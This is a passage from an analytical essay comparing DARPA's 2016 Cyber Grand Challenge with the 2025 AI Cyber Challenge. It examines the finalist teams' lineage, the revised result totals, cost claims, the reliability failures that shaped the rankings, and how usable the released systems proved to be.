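Mayhem stopped submitting partway through the final. The team asked to restart it, but DARPA found no fault in its own equipment and refused, since the machines had to run without help. "Sometimes that means autonomous systems fail," said Mike Walker, DARPA's program manager. The team never established the cause. Nighswander recalls that Mayhem seemed to have fallen behind and was sending answers for rounds that had already ended. He and his colleagues assumed they had lost and started giving away their T-shirts. But Mayhem's early lead and the points that even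 an idle machine collected were enough to win.

By the time of AIxCC, Nighswander worked at Theori. The company did not enter the small-business track because it felt it knew too little about the contest to write a good proposal. It joined the open track in May 2024 and assigned two employees to the project. According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), its system came first in the semifinal. Theori cites having employees who had been on the winning CGC team as one of its strengths.

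Despite their experience, they designed RoboDuck differently from Mayhem, which combined fuzzing and symbolic execution. RoboDuck also ran fuzzers, but Theori stresses that it could go from a suspected flaw to a proof of vulnerability without either technique.

Mayhem's breakdown in 2016 had parallels in the AI Cyber Challenge final. Zhang and colleagues found that system-wide failures stopped both RoboDuck and Buttercup after the third or fourth of the final's seven phases. After the semifinal, Theori had called robustness perhaps the most important quality of a fully automatic system, though it did not mention 2016.

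ForAllSecure was not among the AIxCC finalists. It turned Mayhem, a research prototype in 2014, into a commercial testing product. Ned, a member of its 2016 team, said on the company's podcast that he had gone into full-time vulnerability research, using automated tools and assisting them where necessary.

### SIFT, and three finalists with no known link

Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), the research company behind Lacrosse, had worked on automatic fuzzing since before the CGC. David Musliner and colleagues at SIFT published papers on two systems, FuzzBuster in 2013 and FuzzBomb in 2016. They described FuzzBomb as finding and repairing vulnerabilities fully autonomously. Zhang and colleagues cite both papers for the way Lacrosse coordinates its fuzzing. Musliner was also on the Lacrosse team.

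It is less certain whether FuzzBomb competed in the CGC. Its date and purpose fit, and the notes to CTF Radiooo's *LACROSSE's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025), a podcast interview with Musliner and two teammates, mention the team's "previous competitions" without naming them. The citations also don't establish that Lacrosse contains FuzzBomb's code, as opposed to its ideas. Lacrosse was also built on newer software, including a planning system that SIFT described in 2021 and a recent library for directing LLMs. Lacrosse finished last, so if it did inherit much from FuzzBomb, this brought little success.

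Team Atlanta, the winner, has no established link with the CGC. DARPA credits its members with success in hacking competitions and at academic conferences but does not mention the CGC. Team Atlanta says it built its first LLM-based system, Skynet, within four or five months in 2023. Early in 2024, some members from the security company Zellic left to enter the small-business track, for which Georgia Tech and Samsung were not eligible. The final report from Team Atlanta (2025) has more than 20 authors, and one of them could plausibly have worked on a CGC system.

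Team Atlanta has no known link to a CGC team, yet it was the only finalist to keep a form of symbolic execution, and its methods most resembled those of 2016. OpenSSF's *From Skeptics to Believers* (2026), an interview with the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, describes a group that initially doubted AI tools and then added them to older techniques. Theori, which included veterans of the team that won in 2016, moved furthest from that year's methods. By 2025 anyone in the field could learn symbolic execution from published papers and free tools.

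The other two finalists with no known link came mainly from universities. Texas A&M led Fuzzing Brain, and Northwestern led a group of five universities that made up 42-b3yond-6ug.

### Capture the flag as a common source

Many competitors and organizers in both contests shared a background in capture the flag. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) traces DEF CON's annual competition back to 1996 and describes the two usual formats. The CGC's final used the attack-and-defense format, while its qualifying event was closer to the "jeopardy" format, in which teams solve separate puzzles for points. Walker had played and organized such games, and in 2015 he promised the DEF CON audience something like "a gigantic eSports event" with machines as contestants.

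The games also gave people a reason to practice the skills a CRS needs, including quickly finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, proving it and fixing it without breaking the program. ForAllSecure's staff overlapped heavily with the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, which Nighswander captained. Theori's players compete on a joint team, the Maple Mallard Magistrates, which won the DEF CON contest in 2024 for the third year in a row.

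DARPA credits Theori with eight DEF CON victories. ForAllSecure credited PPP with at least five. Five plus the Magistrates' three makes eight, so Theori's total probably includes PPP's wins. If so, some of the same wins count toward both Theori's record in 2025 and that of Mayhem's builders in 2016.

AIxCC dropped the attacks on rivals, but its challenges kept some features of capture-the-flag contests. Zhang and colleagues identify at least three planted flaws as capture-the-flag-style backdoors. The organizers had marked them with the word "flag", and a CRS could fix them just by deleting the backdoor code.

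This shared background makes it harder to judge what AIxCC took from the CGC. Planted flaws, proofs that a computer can check and points for speed are familiar to people who organize hacking contests, so AIxCC's designers could have arrived at them without studying the CGC.

### DARPA's own people

Perri Adams, who created AIxCC, came from the same community. DARPA's *Perri Adams* describes Adams as a longtime player who had helped organize the DEF CON contest and belonged to the security club at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Adams was a technical adviser at DARPA before becoming a program manager there, and later became a special assistant to the agency's director.

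Andrew Carney, who was managing AIxCC by the time of the final, had also played in and organized capture-the-flag contests. According to DARPA's *Andrew Carney*, he had earlier advised the agency on research into reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source), program analysis, automated program repair and cooperation between people and machines. He then worked in the security research group at the bank HSBC before returning to DARPA to run AIxCC, and he held a second post at ARPA-H.

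Carney's earlier work at DARPA is the best evidence here that the agency kept people with relevant expertise. It does not show a direct handover from Walker, since neither official profile mentions the CGC. Carney's profile also does not name the programs he advised. He may have advised Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), which DARPA ran between the two contests and whose title matches his work on people and machines. A connection from the CGC through CHESS to AIxCC is therefore plausible, but Carney's career alone cannot establish it.

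## What DARPA says it learned, and how far the results support it

DARPA's press release for the August 2023 launch didn't mention the CGC, but its press office brought it up when Fox News asked about prize contests. Staff said the CGC had helped with visualization and produced "advanced cyber reasoning systems now in commercial use". They listed it beside contests for driverless cars and robots, as evidence that prizes attract new people to a problem. That claim is about prize contests in general and doesn't show that anyone designed AIxCC from the CGC's results.

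The stronger statements linking the two contests come from outside DARPA. Some researchers call AIxCC a "spiritual successor" to the CGC, and Kim and colleagues, from the winning team, write that it "builds on that foundation". SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle* traces the term "cyber reasoning system" to the CGC and suggests that DARPA researchers may have coined it.

### What DARPA concluded in 2016

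Mike Walker made modest claims for the CGC. The Department of War's *DARPA*, a news story from the week of the final, reports that he compared the machines to Stanley, the car that won DARPA's driverless race in 2005. Stanley couldn't drive on streets or handle traffic, but it changed what people thought possible. The CGC machines likewise ran only on a very simple research operating system and used huge computing power on small programs. The bugs they found were less complex than real ones, and Walker expected that such machines would need a great deal of engineering before they could guard a working network.

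The results support a claim of that scope. Machines had done the whole job without human help, on simplified software, and had proved 20 of 82 programs vulnerable.

AIxCC used real projects, which addressed most of the shortcomings on Walker's list. This suggests the list may have influenced AIxCC's design, but competitors in the Cyber Grand Challenge had complained about its artificial software at the time, so DARPA did not need the list to know about the problem.

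### The totals, and the recount

Carney gave the first totals on stage at DEF CON in August 2025, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, and Zhang and colleagues published a higher count of zero-days, which are real flaws that the software's maintainers had not known about.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, later count |
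|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 | 25 |
| Real flaws patched | — | 11 | 12 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The 68 percent in DARPA's corrected release is the share of all 63 flaws that the teams patched, although the release describes it as a share of the flaws they identified. The teams patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found, up only from 68 percent (15 of 22) in the semifinal. Most of the increase in patches therefore came from finding more flaws.

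The totals also combine the work of all seven teams. Team Atlanta, the most productive, submitted 43 distinct valid proofs and 31 correct patches, so someone who installed only the winning system should expect results below those totals.

Every finalist found at least one zero-day. Of the 18 that DARPA originally announced, 12 were in Java and six in C, one of which the maintainers had found and fixed in parallel. All 11 patches were for Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days across ten projects. They don't explain the increase, although disclosure to maintainers was still under way when DARPA announced its figure.

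These finds are the clearest advance on 2016. The CGC used programs written for the contest, so no flaw in them could have mattered to anyone outside it. Tyler Nighswander, who worked on both Mayhem and Theori's system, said on DARPA's podcast that finding real bugs while running practice challenges was the most surprising part of AIxCC.

### Why the two rounds are not a before-and-after test

DARPA presents the rise from 37 to 86 percent as evidence that the technology advanced. It probably did, but almost everything else changed as well.

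In the semifinal, nearly 40 systems worked on five projects, according to DARPA (2024). SIGNAL Media reports a limit of four hours and $100 per challenge. Only the top seven teams reached the final, where each had more than $900 per challenge for LLMs alone. The final also added challenges that limited the search to one proposed change. Commercial models had also improved between the two rounds, independently of the teams' work.

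The planted flaws in the final may also have been easier to find. Ordinary fuzzing found 54 percent of the flaws in Zhang and colleagues' test, a larger share than all the semifinal systems together found in the semifinal. Even allowing for the advantages fuzzing had in that test, a method that predates LLMs could have produced much of the apparent improvement under the final's conditions. Running the 2024 systems on the 2025 challenges would have been a cleaner test.

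The organizers had also changed the rules to correct two mistakes. One was the semifinal rule that tied a patch's score to the system's own proof. It penalized systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery, and it may have lowered the semifinal's patch count.

The second mistake was adapting each semifinal project separately, which took a lot of engineering. For the final, the organizers adopted OSS-Fuzz, which already had a standard way to build and test more than 1,000 projects. They also replaced the semifinal's restricted environment with cloud accounts that the teams managed themselves. This gave teams more freedom but also more infrastructure that could fail.

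Before the final, the organizers held three unscored rounds with a separate set of challenges, so that both they and the teams could find faults. Carney called these rounds "extreme integration events" on *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation. Teams had 8 to 12 hours per task, and the scale and difficulty increased with each round.

### Patching over finding

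Carney's main lesson is that finding flaws is of limited use unless somebody fixes them. In 2024 he told Federal News Network that automated repair had lagged behind automated discovery, which is why the scoring favored patches.

This was a premise of AIxCC, so the contest could not really test it. The better evidence comes from maintainers. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that curl stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, criticized Google for sending valid reports without fixes, which they called "CVE slop" (a CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known flaws).

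The contest did show that machines can now write many of these patches, but patch quality is still a weak point. Eight of the final's 99 bundles were wrong. In seven of them, the system had matched the right proof and patch, but the patch didn't work. Maintainers therefore still have to review the patches they receive.

### Tasks modeled on developers' work

Carney also credits the contest's realism. The systems received what developers receive, such as bug reports and proposed changes, and began each task when a developer would need it done. For instance, a new release triggered a scan of all the code, and a proposed change triggered a scan of that change.

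The final supports this lesson, mostly through problems that would not have come up in software written for a contest. The Java library PDFBox came with its own copy of a fuzzer, which replaced the one the systems had installed. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run. The organizers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tested each proof only once and threw away ones that would have counted.

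The realism had limits. Five challenges had no harness, and the organizers excluded them from the score. More importantly, a computer judged the patches, so the competition didn't test whether maintainers would accept unexpected code from a stranger.

### Skeptics as a good sign

Carney told OpenSSF that skepticism from informed experts is "fuel" for DARPA, because it suggests that a question is hard enough to be worth asking. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for AIxCC, said on the agency's podcast that the competitors themselves had expected traditional program analysis to win but changed their minds as they worked.

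Carney's favorite example is a real bug that Team Atlanta found in SQLite, a widely used database, during the semifinal. Two Google research groups later wrote that this discovery had inspired them, and Carney says prominent critics then began to change their views.

This is a believable account of how opinion shifted, but it is hard to test as a rule for choosing projects, because projects that fail have skeptics too. The skeptics were also partly right, since all seven finalists still relied on fuzzing, and the LLMs contributed most where fuzzing got stuck.

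### What a fix costs

Carney was surprised by how little the systems cost to run. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, counting each proof, patch, verdict on a flaw report or bundle as a success. Carney said the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on LLMs.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the contest's records. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the tallies in Zhang and colleagues, which exclude duplicates, total only about 430 correct submissions, or roughly $830 each. By this count, even Theori, the cheapest, spent about $420 per success. DARPA may have included duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

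Even $830 is modest compared with the rewards that companies pay for bug reports, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But that figure covers only computing, not the two years of engineering or the labor of checking the results. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code attempt all 63 flaws three times, the LLM cost $119.53 and the review took a person-week.

Automated bug-finding was also cheap before the AI Cyber Challenge. Brumley reported in 2018 that Mayhem's study of Debian had cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per working exploit. These costs aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figure, because Mayhem was testing small programs in bulk and wrote no patches. They do suggest that the low cost of repairing a large project was what was new in 2025.

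The 45-minute average needs similar care. It covers the patches that teams submitted, so it leaves out the flaws that nobody managed to fix.

### Reliability decided much of the ranking

Carney, Fisher and DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, emphasize speed, cost and patching. Zhang and colleagues put reliability first and conclude that it accounts for most of the gap in scores.

Their evidence is mainly when each team scored. Team Atlanta kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits and Theori stalled partway. Wireshark is a likely cause of the stalls, because its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total, and could fill a system's disks. Theori's system also seems to have still been working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. Lacrosse ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work and never recovered.

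The systems that kept running had faults too. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for finding flaws, second to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but a bug in its submission code left it with only 14.2 for patches. Shellphish set its LLM budget incorrectly. Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, without reporting an error.

Zhang and colleagues did not calculate how many points teams lost to each failure, and they could not confirm every cause, because teams chose which records to send the organizers. Some of the gap also came from inaccurate submissions. But the pattern is strong, because many of the flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find came in the third phase or later, when a system mainly needed to still be working.

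Carney accepts part of this, calling the scoreboard an accurate record of the contest but not of what the systems could do. He also said the practice rounds were important in making the final run smoothly. That may be true of the organizers' equipment, but several teams' systems still broke down. Team Atlanta's Taesoo Kim recalled finding a serious fault six hours before the deadline and waking colleagues at 5 a.m. to fix it.

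Mayhem's stall in 2016 was a similar failure. It lasted for about the final 30 rounds, according to fuzyll, who attributes it to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, Mayhem's builders describe checking the machine's temperature and power use and concluding that it was still under heavy load.

Mayhem could stall and still win in 2016 because the CGC's rules gave points even to an idle machine. In 2025 an idle system earned nothing, so AIxCC penalized unreliability more heavily than the CGC had, although none of DARPA's statements presents this as a lesson from Mayhem.

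Zhang and colleagues also want future organizers to record why systems fail, enter a simple baseline system and add a track with small budgets. They suggest a format in which systems attack one another's patches, which would bring back a central feature of the CGC.

### From release to use

DARPA's last lesson is that a technically successful system also needs funding to bring it into use. After the 2016 final, the agency published the code that the machines had produced, including patches and attacks. For AIxCC, it made the prizes conditional on teams releasing the systems themselves. Four systems were available on 8 August 2025, the day of the announcement, and all seven were available by late September.

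DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million for teams that apply their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. Winchell said each finalist could receive up to $200,000, paid in increments of $10,000.

Officials were confident that the tools were ready. Fisher said that people could "just go download and start using this". Seven months after the final, Chin and colleagues called all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. They found that most of the released code still depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting services, in ways that made it hard to combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

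"Largely unusable" slightly overstates the problem. The researchers' table shows that three teams had released standalone versions and that Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits' version runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, were also introducing a remedy called OSS-CRS. It is a common framework that runs such systems on one machine and caps their LLM spending.

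To test the framework, the researchers moved three bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system into it, which took between one and just over four person-days each. They ran these on eight open-source projects, with up to 24 hours and $50 of LLM use per project, and found ten new bugs, three of them severe. As of March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth, and the other six reports were awaiting a response. The test shows that the techniques work outside the contest, but the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary fuzzing, so it's unclear how many of the ten bugs fuzzing would have found.

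OpenSSF now hosts a working group where the former competitors share results. In another episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Jeff Diecks, who leads the foundation's work on AIxCC, reported that 42-b3yond-6ug had found bugs in Linux kernel components and that developers had accepted some of its patches. He said Fuzzing Brain had done the same for the printing system CUPS and had also helped write new harnesses for it. Carney said that some suggested patches were nearly identical to the ones maintainers adopted. These examples are encouraging, but they come from people promoting the program and don't show how many patches maintainers rejected.

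Maintainers of several projects found it too aggressive when teams introduced themselves by submitting AI-written patches directly to the review queue. The working group now suggests that teams first open an issue explaining what the system found and how, with the patch attached for the maintainer to consider.
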